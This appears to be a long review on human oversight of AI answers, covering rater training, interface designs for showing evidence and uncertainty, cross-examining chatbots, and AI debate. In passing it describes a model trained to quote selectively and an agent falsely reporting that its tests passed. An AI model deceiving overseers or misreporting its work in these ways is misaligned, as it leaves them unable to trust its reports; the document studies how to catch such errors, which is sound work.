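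The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisors, always with feedback. On the final question, an AI with a perfect record persuaded people 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisors were 51% and 45%, which was not a significant difference. People were already inclined to follow the AI in the first conversation. They mostly lost trust when it made mistakes, rather than gaining it when it was right.

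People without feedback had some ability to detect errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 48% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. But those who resisted several falsehoods did not trust the assistant less in the final conversation. A rater might likewise reject individual errors without realising that the model is unreliable on the whole subject.

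Feedback probably worked better here than in lie-detection training because the participants had an easier lesson. They met the same assistant each time, and it was usually either always right or always wrong. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or bad, and right 30% of the time. After four errors in a row, it is 2,401 times as likely to be the bad one as the good one. Lie-detection trainees usually have to learn which weak cues distinguish liars from honest people. If a cue appears in 55% of lies and 45% of truths, someone would need to see about 390 lies and 390 truths to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference with a standard statistical test.

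Raters face the harder problem, because they have to find the wrong answers from a model that is often right. Suppose, as before, that 5% of wrong answers contain a contradiction, compared with 1% of right ones. A rater would need about 280 answers of each kind to confirm this difference in the same way. The developer could do this more efficiently by combining results from many answers and telling raters how useful each cue is.

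These experiments are a limited guide to rater training because the participants were mostly students with no financial reason to be accurate, and the assistant, unlike most real ones, was always wrong. But one result may matter for choosing raters. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted the assistant slightly better, while those who said they knew more about the subject did not. Only 3% of these self-ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence about real experts.

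### Lessons and warnings for people who use AI

Some recent studies have tested lessons about AI on people who use it. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, including practice in evaluating answers. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half the prompts left out important information and so tended to produce poor answers.

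The 76 pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the 40 pupils who had not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. But they were not significantly better at telling good prompts from incomplete ones (a d-prime of 0.53 compared with 0.28), so the workshop may mainly have made them readier to act on doubts they already had.

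Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than assigning pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The two groups may therefore have differed from the start. Puppart and Aru (2025), whom they cite, found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

Knowing more about AI does not guarantee better judgement. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who role-played a language model being trained scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire than 133 in a control group. Yet trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both had read about AI's limitations. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI did not predict how well they used it. Developers should therefore test raters' judgements as well as their knowledge of AI.

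*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a warning much shorter than a workshop, a single sentence reminding people to verify the information. About 400 crowdworkers answered questions and then saw advice from GPT-4o, and some also saw the reminder. The researchers arranged for the advice to be good half the time. One task used logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, and the other asked people to estimate quantities. The table covers cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer. For estimates, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it.

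| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, no warning | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Logic, warning | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Estimates, no warning | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Estimates, warning | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |

The same sentence seems to have made people more sensitive on the logic questions and only more sceptical on the other task. The improvement was only just significant (p = 0.04), and each person answered just two questions per task, so it may not be repeatable. The researchers expect people to start ignoring a warning that appears on every answer, and a rater who sees hundreds of answers a week would probably stop noticing it quickly.

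None of these studies trained professional raters or taught people what different kinds of inconsistency mean. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests teaching users that a model's explanations can be inconsistent, or can misrepresent how it reached its answer, but does not test this.

### A lesson for raters

The evidence supports a more specific lesson than "be careful, AI makes mistakes". Suppose a rater is judging a long answer about a drug. The answer gives the daily dose as 50 mg in one paragraph and 500 mg in the summary. It lists five side effects at first and only four later. It also says twice that the drug is safe during pregnancy, which is false.

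The rater should start by classifying each inconsistency, as CREST advises interviewers to do. The two doses contradict each other, while the missing side effect is only an omission, which gives little reason to doubt the answer. The rater should still check any new detail in a later answer, because details added by a model may be less reliable than those added by a witness.

Next, she should discount the doubtful claim instead of rejecting the whole answer. The contradiction about the dose does not make the list of side effects wrong. If an answer's conclusion depends on the contradictory claim, as it did in the explanation about Brazil's population, she should doubt the conclusion too. But a model that contradicts itself about a dose may also be unreliable on other facts about the drug. The developer should therefore measure how accurate the other claims in contradictory answers are, and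 tell raters how much to discount them.

The rater should also check important claims that are consistent with the rest of the answer. The statement about pregnancy is the most dangerous one in the answer, but looking for contradictions would not expose it. Chen's video presenting AI as a machine made people react more strongly to contradictions without making their answers more accurate, and a lesson that covered only contradictions could have the same effect.

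Raters should practise on answers that the developer knows to be right or wrong, and be told after each one whether they judged it correctly and why. The practice set should include wrong answers that are consistent and right answers that contain a contradiction. If every wrong answer contradicted itself, raters would learn to trust consistent answers. Unkelbach's participants learned from feedback to associate clear print with falsehood, so a badly chosen practice set could also teach raters a false rule. Raters should also know roughly how often the model is right, so that a practice set full of errors does not lead them to think most of its answers are wrong.

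No experiment has tested this lesson as a whole, and it won't help much if raters have no time to apply it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were shown suggestions labelled as coming from an AI while annotating data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. Paying raters by the answer would give them a reason to ignore the lesson, since looking up a dose takes longer than approving it.

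### Scoring the lesson

To test whether the lesson works, the developer could give it to a randomly chosen group of raters, then mix answers of known accuracy into every rater's normal work. Counting only the errors they catch would make a rater who rejects everything look perfect. Even d-prime can mislead if calculated only across all answers, because raters can raise it just by relying more on contradictions.

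The invented figures below show how many answers a rater accepts out of 100 right ones and 100 wrong ones. Ten of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones contain a contradiction.

| | No lesson | Lesson on contradictions only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and consistent (90) | 76 | 76 | 79 |
| Right but contradictory (10) | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong but consistent (70) | 53 | 53 | 35 |
| Wrong and contradictory (30) | 15 | 3 | 5 |
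| d′, all answers | 0.45 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| d′, consistent answers only | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.16 |

The lesson that covers only contradictions improves the rater's overall score, but she still accepts 53 of the 70 consistent wrong answers. If the developer later trains the model to stop contradicting itself, the rater's improvement will disappear. The full lesson also helps her judge consistent answers, so it should remain useful. With 200 test answers, one rater's overall d-prime has a standard error of about 0.2, so the developer would need to average over many raters to detect the smaller improvement. Repeating the test months later would show whether the effect lasts, which none of the AI studies has measured.

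The test should cover other persuasive cues, such as citations, in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions before and after seeing a model's answer, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when the model disagreed with them, they were much more likely to adopt its answer if a citation seemed to support it, even when the answer was wrong. They adopted right answers 77% of the time with a supporting citation and 34% without one, and wrong answers 65% of the time with one and 8% without.

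Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which is less demanding than requiring better judgement. The requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider might try to meet the requirement with a general warning, but overseers who are aware of automation bias may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

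## What should an oversight interface show?

A general warning leaves overseers to find the errors themselves. An interface can help more by showing the model's sources, the evidence on each claim, the model's other attempts at the question, or an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong. But a link or a percentage can also mislead overseers who never examine it, because it makes the answer look sound.

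### Source links

In the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, half the answers came with three links to web pages. Kim and colleagues found that people with links accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones:

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
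| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and hardly changed how readily they accepted answers in general. Explanations mostly changed how readily people accepted answers and did little to help them tell which were right. Even with links, people did little better than guessing on these misleading questions.

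Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people accepted its answer 80% of the time if there were no links, 76% if there were links they did not open, and still 63% if they opened one. When people opened a link, they spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1). People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious.

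Links can also influence people who don't open them. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding links raised people's rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7 and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%, although only 28% opened a link. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they went against Theta when it gave no sources. That rule works only if a model cites sources more often when it is right. The doctors in the previous section's experiment accepted far more wrong answers when a citation seemed to support those answers.

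The links in Kim's experiment were also unusually good, since they all led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, cites research in which about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations did not support the answer. An overseer can't tell which citations are unsupportive without clicking them, so a designer would do better to show the relevant passage on the screen.

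### Evidence instead of verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested passages of this kind at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. It made 50 attempts at each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of attempts that agreed as its confidence.

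The AI fact-checker was right 88% of the time, compared with 75% for individual crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore looked for the best way to help people judge those 280 sentences and let the AI decide the rest.

Different groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Quotations shown with the search results, but without reasoning or a verdict, worked best. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with quotations were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters with no help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, not a significant difference.

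Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also made raters significantly less accurate when the verdict was wrong, even though the AI's confidence on these sentences was never above 62%. Showing the verdict alone did no significant harm. Search results alone and paired arguments for opposite verdicts made no detectable difference, perhaps because raters ignored them.

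A rater who sees only quotations has to work out what they imply, and may reach a better conclusion than the AI did. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when the quotations are misleading, because Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, and a wrong verdict can rest on good evidence. The model that Wen and colleagues trained in 2024 learned to quote selectively from a passage, and an overseer who saw only its quotations would have had no protection against this.

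Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority votes of people who had seen quotations gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the raters in this round could include people from earlier ones. By a later round, practice had raised unaided raters' accuracy from 75% to 83% on the full set, and quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences. Showing the full output with a confidence score now made raters less accurate overall. An interface that suits beginners may therefore need to change within months.

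Offering alternatives instead of a single verdict does not solve the problem either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the model's own answer was right, but when it was wrong the rise was only 5 points and not significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

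### Several attempts side by side

An overseer can also check whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, but few people do this by hand. All ten people who tried *RELIC* (2023), an early tool for this, said they would never do it in an ordinary chatbot. Earlier interviews for the project suggested why. One person could compare at most three answers, and planned to trust the model if they agreed.

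The tool splits an answer into short claims, turns each one into a question, looks for replies in the model's other attempts, and groups those that mean the same thing. Small bars above the text show how many attempts support each claim and how many do not. Clicking a bar shows the alternatives.

The ten users checked a biography of Don Featherstone, who created the pink plastic lawn flamingo. One kept the birth year 1936 because more than half of the model's attempts gave it. Another changed "2007" to "2000s" because the attempts disagreed about the exact year, which made the sentence less likely to be wrong but also less informative. One said it was comforting to see all the orange bars, which marked a lack of support, turn blue after editing. Blue meant only that the text now matched what the model usually wrote. Nobody measured whether the edited biographies were more accurate. Three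 users also asked for outside evidence.

A later experiment, reported in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), did count errors. Its 15 participants were blind or partially sighted people who rely on AI to describe pictures they cannot check by eye. They looked for unreliable claims in a single description, in a list of nine (three each from three models), or in a merged version that showed where the nine agreed and disagreed. The table leaves out matters of opinion and irrelevant comments.

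| | One description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or speculative claims they caught | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

People trusted the descriptions less when they saw the variations, but they did not become suspicious of everything. With the merged version, 88% of their reports were correct, compared with 78% for a single description. The raw counts exaggerate the benefit because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. The researchers did not report how many errors people missed, and they picked pictures likely to make the models disagree.

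When people could compare descriptions, inconsistency was the reason for about 95% of their reports. With a single description, the most common reason was a lack of detail. People would probably have missed a mistake that all nine descriptions shared, so displays of this kind have the same weakness as other evidence based on agreement.

Using models from different companies reduces that weakness. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a single model's answers hardly varied when researchers told it to imitate different experts, while answers from different providers' models varied much more. When three of those models labelled 825 remarks that experts had already labelled, their majority label was less accurate the more they disagreed. An interface could use such disagreement to show experts which claims to read first, as long as nobody assumes that the claims the models agree on are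 right.

### What happens to unmarked claims

Readers often miss contradictions, so Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight them. But readers may then assume that everything else has passed a check. In *RELIC*'s trial, one user said the highlighted words took almost all his attention, so he ignored the separate list of claims.

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found a similar problem with news headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, the false headlines without warnings seemed more accurate. People apparently took the lack of a warning to mean that fact-checkers had approved the story. The two experiments had 6,739 participants, according to MIT News.

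If an interface's error marker works, overseers can reasonably trust an unmarked claim somewhat more, but the claim is still unverified. *HILL* (2024), a tool that flags likely errors in AI answers, caught between 60% and 67% of wrong answers in its own evaluation. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are wrong, and a marker flags 12 of those and four correct ones. Eight of the 84 unmarked claims are then wrong, so an unmarked claim has about a 90% chance of being right, up from 80%.

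Whether the marker helps depends on how carefully the overseer reads those 84 claims. If she finds half of all errors by reading carefully, she catches ten of the 20 without the marker. With it, she catches 16 if she reads the unmarked claims just as carefully, but only 12 if she stops reading them. A marker that detects only contradictions could easily catch just eight errors, and if she relied on it alone, she would catch fewer errors than with no marker.

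Pennycook and colleagues found that tagging true headlines as "verified" stopped untagged headlines from looking approved. An oversight interface could similarly label every claim, including those that nobody has checked. But "verified" is a verdict, and Jain's raters relied too much on verdicts that came with other information. It would be safer for labels to describe the check, such as "quotation found on this page", "conflicts with the third paragraph", "no source found" or "not checked". No experiment in this literature has compared such labels with ordinary highlighting in AI answers.

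### Displays of uncertainty

A confidence score can show degrees of confidence instead of dividing claims into marked and unmarked. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, but attempts to convey confidence through the interface have had less success. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compared six conditions in which chatbot answers came with different indicators of factuality, including percentages, confidence bubbles and sources. No two conditions differed significantly in how accurate people thought the answers were.

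Across all conditions, people rated correct answers slightly more accurate than incorrect ones, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 55% of the time. People also rated medical answers less accurate than answers about gardening or mathematics.

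An interface that displays a model's confidence can be no more informative than the confidence score itself. Xu and colleagues found that, on three tests of whether people and models could detect deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as chance. Showing that confidence as a percentage would have given overseers a false sense of precision on the questions that matter most for safety.

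A chatbot's expression of doubt may be more useful for prompting people to check the evidence than as evidence about the answer. Sohn and colleagues had six people answer quiz questions with a chatbot, whose answers sometimes began with "I'm not sure". The citations either supported the answer or led to an unrelated page. People opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% when it didn't. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a supporting citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

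The pilot had only six participants, so this is at most a hint, and the figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that people who hadn't opened the source accepted about 99% of the answers with unrelated citations and 62% of those with matching ones. But people should have needed to open the source to tell the two apart. The pilot measured how often people accepted answers, not how often they judged them correctly. Half the answers were wrong, and a page can support a wrong answer. If the chatbot began every answer with "I'm not sure", people would probably stop reacting to the phrase.

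### Asking for a judgement first

An interface can also withhold the AI's answer until the overseer has recorded her own. This is an example of cognitive forcing, the term researchers use for designs that make people think before they accept advice. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that requiring an initial decision can reduce overreliance. An overseer who has already answered at least notices when the AI disagrees with her, and she has a reason to find out why.

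However, people easily abandon an answer they have recorded. In the experiment about Nobel laureates, Lee and colleagues asked people for their own answer before they read anything by the AI. Of the 19 people who answered correctly and then saw only wrong passages, 18 gave the wrong answer afterwards. When the passages disagreed but most were wrong, 11 of 16 did the same. These figures may overstate how many people changed their minds, because the final question was part of a reading test and some people may have reported what the passages said. Everyone recorded an answer first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so helped.

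Asking raters for a first opinion also takes time. Jain's raters managed about 14 sentences an hour, or roughly four minutes each. If this step adds a minute, they would rate about a fifth fewer sentences an hour. Someone who knows nothing about the subject would spend that minute guessing, and might then defend the guess.

People may also dislike the designs that protect them. Kim's participants accepted 68% of wrong answers when they saw only links and 77% when they also saw an explanation, but they rated the justification of those answers much lower with only links (3.9 compared with 5.4). A firm that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would add the explanation. But people can also prefer a protective design. Of the 15 people who compared picture descriptions, 11 ranked the short summary of agreements and disagreements first.

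Getting people to disagree with the AI more often doesn't necessarily improve oversight. In the preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Forcing people to think first is worthwhile only if they have evidence to consider.

### A screen for a five-claim answer

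Suppose a town council asks an AI whether to repair or replace an old footbridge. The AI recommends repair and supports this with five claims. An official must approve the advice before it goes to the councillors.

The screen first shows the overseer the question and a list of the available documents, but not the AI's recommendation. She records which facts would settle the question and, if she has one, her provisional view. She can enter "don't know" so that she doesn't have to defend a guess.

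Next, the screen shows the five claims in order of how much the decision depends on them. Ordering them by the model's confidence could put a confident error where she looks least. The evidence in the middle column below appears beside each claim. She marks the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to tell before she sees what is in the last column.

| Claim | Evidence shown at once | Shown after she records a judgement |
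|---|---|---|
| The bridge is safe for another ten years | Inspection report: safe for ten years if the council replaces the eastern support | All ten attempts, from several models, agree with the claim |
| Repair would cost £240,000 | Builder's estimate: £240,000, excluding the supports | All ten attempts agree |
| Replacement would cost £900,000 | No source found | Six attempts say £900,000 and four say £600,000 |
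| Repair would cost less than a fifth as much as replacement | Calculation from the two figures above: 27% | Marked as a contradiction |
| The bridge opened in 1968 | Council website: 1968 | All ten attempts agree |

The contradiction in the fourth claim is the easiest error to see, but it matters little because repair would still be much cheaper. The most important problem is in the first two claims, on which every attempt agrees. The bridge is safe only if the council replaces a support, and the estimate leaves out that cost. A screen that showed only contradictions and disagreements would have directed the official to the third and fourth claims and left the first two looking sound.

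For the first claim, she also has to read the text around the quoted passage in the inspection report, because the software that chose the quotation may have cut off something important. Doing this for all five claims would take too long. The screen labels the claim about the year the bridge opened like the others, but lets her skip it because it does not affect the decision.

Finally, she sees the AI's full answer, with its explanation and recommendation. She will probably have guessed the recommendation from the claims, but she has already judged the evidence without seeing the AI's argument. She records whether she approves the answer, rejects it or is sending it to an engineer, and which claim decided it. If she has changed her provisional view, she records the evidence that changed it. In this case, she should send the answer back and ask for the cost of the support and a source for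 the replacement cost.

The last box on the screen prompts the overseer to say what the five claims leave out. Xu and colleagues show why an interface that breaks answers into parts needs this box. They had GPT-5-mini divide difficult questions into smaller ones and gave people the parts it had low confidence in. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, though the sample was small, and did not raise it on the tests of deception. In one test, people had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task into questions about gardening, none of which were about whether the AI was being deceptive.

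## Does questioning the AI or hearing the opposing case help?

An interface can show an overseer only the evidence that somebody thought to include. Witnesses in court may also leave out whatever does not suit their story, so the opposing lawyer can question them and then present a rival case. Overseers can try both with an AI, by questioning the model themselves or having another model argue against it.

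### Questions a liar has not prepared for

Some psychologists have tried to strengthen the cues to lying instead of teaching judges to read weak ones. Because liars rehearse, one method is to ask a question they don't expect, such as where everyone sat at a restaurant. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* explains that an honest person can remember the answer, while a liar has to invent one on the spot. In one experiment it describes, liars' and truth tellers' accounts of their travel plans did not differ when the questions were expected, but liars gave fewer details when the questions were unexpected.

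Meta-analyses usually combine this method with making the interview more mentally demanding and encouraging people to say more. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017), in *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, reported 71% accuracy with these methods, compared with 56% in standard interviews. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, objected that this average mixed human judges with statistical formulas, and that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low. According to *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, accuracy was 78% for the formulas and 62% for people when the two were separated.

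In *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) considered only human observers. On average, these observers were right 60% of the time, or 55% after a correction for bias, which is hardly better than the 54% people achieve in ordinary lie-detection experiments. But observers who knew which cues to look for were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Better questions may therefore make a cue more valid without helping a judge who doesn't know about it. Mac Giolla and Luke warn of publication bias, large differences between studies and a lack of research on liars who take countermeasures.

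### Evidence held back until the suspect has answered

Another method, the strategic use of evidence, relies on facts the interviewer already has. Suppose a camera filmed a suspect entering a shop shortly before a theft. If the interviewer shows him the film first, he can say he went in to buy milk. If she first asks what he did that afternoon, a guilty suspect may say he was never near the shop, and the film will contradict him. She can also reveal the evidence gradually, starting with the fact that someone saw him in the street.

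*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, and that the guilty did so more often when interviewers disclosed the evidence late or gradually instead of at the start. Small studies may have exaggerated some of these effects, according to the review. The gap of 1.38 standard deviations in the pooled research on liars' consistency covers several ways of interviewing, so it does not measure the benefit of late disclosure alone.

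Disclosing evidence late can also make suspects contradict themselves, according to earlier research cited by Polman, Luther and colleagues in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength*. If the suspect changes his story to fit the film, his lie is no longer consistent, and people notice that kind of contradiction. But *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* points out that the interviewer needs reliable evidence before the interview begins, and that the method takes too much work to use on more than a few suspects.

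### The same methods with a model

Unanticipated questions help expose people's lies because inventing details takes effort. A language model can produce an imaginary seating plan as readily as a real one, so an overseer shouldn't expect a shorter or vaguer answer when the model is making something up. She can still look for contradictions between answers. Suppose a model says that clause 14 of a lease lets the tenant leave after six months. The overseer can open a new conversation, supply the same lease and ask what clause 14 covers, without mentioning early departure. If the model invented the rule, it may now describe the clause differently. If it misreads the clause the same way every time, its answers will agree and this check won't reveal the error.

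The strategic use of evidence applies more directly to overseeing AI. Suppose a programming agent reports that all its tests passed, and the overseer has a log of what it ran. She should ask which tests it ran and what each one returned before she shows it the log, because an agent that has seen the log can adjust its answers to match. A mismatch would show that the report was false, but not whether the agent had lied or made a mistake.

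The method is more useful when an overseer can check only some of the agent's work, because if she had evidence about everything, she wouldn't need the agent's account. If an agent misreports five of 50 steps and she checks ten at random, she has a 69% chance of finding at least one false report, provided the agent can't tell which ten she will check.

### Cross-examining a chatbot

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could find a chatbot's errors by questioning it. In their first study, 192 people answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The chatbot answered three of the four correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. The paper identifies the chatbot as a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in its method section, but as GPT-4 in another passage.

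Participants estimated the probability of each option, questioned the chatbot freely, and then gave a new estimate, taking about seven minutes per question. The instructions encouraged them to cross-examine the chatbot and warned that it tended not to contradict itself. They advised starting a new conversation and asking about the same facts again, and suggested turning each option into a separate true-or-false question.

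People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. They were right in 72 of the 192 cases in which its own answer was wrong, but their overall score implies that they were wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions it had answered correctly.

In 40 of the 72 successes, participants had drawn contradictory information out of the chatbot, worked out the right answer by probing it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the chatbot had supported the right answer this time. Cross-examination seems to have exposed some errors, but the researchers analysed only the successes. Participants may also have found contradictions when the chatbot was right, and rejected some of those 100 correct answers as a result.

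Half the participants also read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each option, before questioning it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference in how much the two groups improved was not statistically significant. They did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, and this difference was statistically significant, but it came from an unplanned analysis. Their final probabilities were slightly less accurate overall, perhaps because trusting a chatbot that is right 75% of the time is a fairly good policy.

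### Why more conversation may not help

These results were less encouraging than those of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Bowman's team thought that cross-examination had contributed to this success. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual exam questions, people who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to be right. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment:

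| Average number of turns by the participant | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Replication | 3.6 | 5.8 |

Longer conversations may not have caused the errors, since people probably asked more about questions they found hard. On questions about a long text, the number of turns was unrelated to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. A person and a model working this way can be more accurate together than either is alone, without anyone detecting an error, but this advantage will shrink as models come to know nearly everything that people do.

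There is still reason to expect little from conversation alone, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the defence of it, and the model can usually see what it has already said. Suppose a model gives a satisfying reply to a follow-up question 95% of the time when its answer is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Each satisfying reply has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. Even if the replies were independent, five of them would raise the probability that the answer is right only from 75% to 80%. An overseer who treated each reply as having a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would put that probability at 96%.

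A follow-up question is more useful if it produces something the overseer can check, such as a page number, a calculation or a figure that conflicts with an earlier one. "Can you explain why?" rarely does, because a model can explain a wrong answer fluently. Asking which fact would show that the answer is wrong at least gives the overseer something to look up.

### Looking things up after reading the AI's answer

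In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them use the internet. They paid 106 freelancers in the UK at least $840 each to judge 48 questions over several weeks. Participants gave an initial probability, read an answer and argument by GPT-4, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

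Twenty minutes of research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people who could earn an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right. Their judgement still had some value, because between the first and last estimates, the odds they gave GPT-4's answer rose by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong.

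Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, and think people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. This could have happened with a question about which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed only in the word for "cry", but GPT-4 also explained that the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Someone who looked those words up and found the translation was correct might trust GPT-4 more. But both sentences began with those words, so the translation didn't show which sentence was better.

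Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. Experts had judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help. The list for the Lojban sentences included checking the opening words. A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73% on average. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, but the group was small and not randomly chosen, so this doesn't show that people do better without AI.

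### Two advocates instead of one

If people tend to look for support for the answer they have just read, it might help to have someone argue against it. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge decides which answer is right. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

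Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can often question it. They assign the consultant the correct answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. A year later, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could consult a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often even though the consultants were still wrong half the time.

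Two more recent experiments tested human judges on factual claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues asked participants about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computers. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, then chose again after either reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy for three rounds.

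| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, but consultancy did not, even though Carro's participants could question the consultant. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, a larger increase than after a debate (58 to 68).

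Carro's two groups started at different levels, which makes them harder to compare. With 92 people in one group and 80 in the other, the gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The changes of mind are better evidence. After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only four switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

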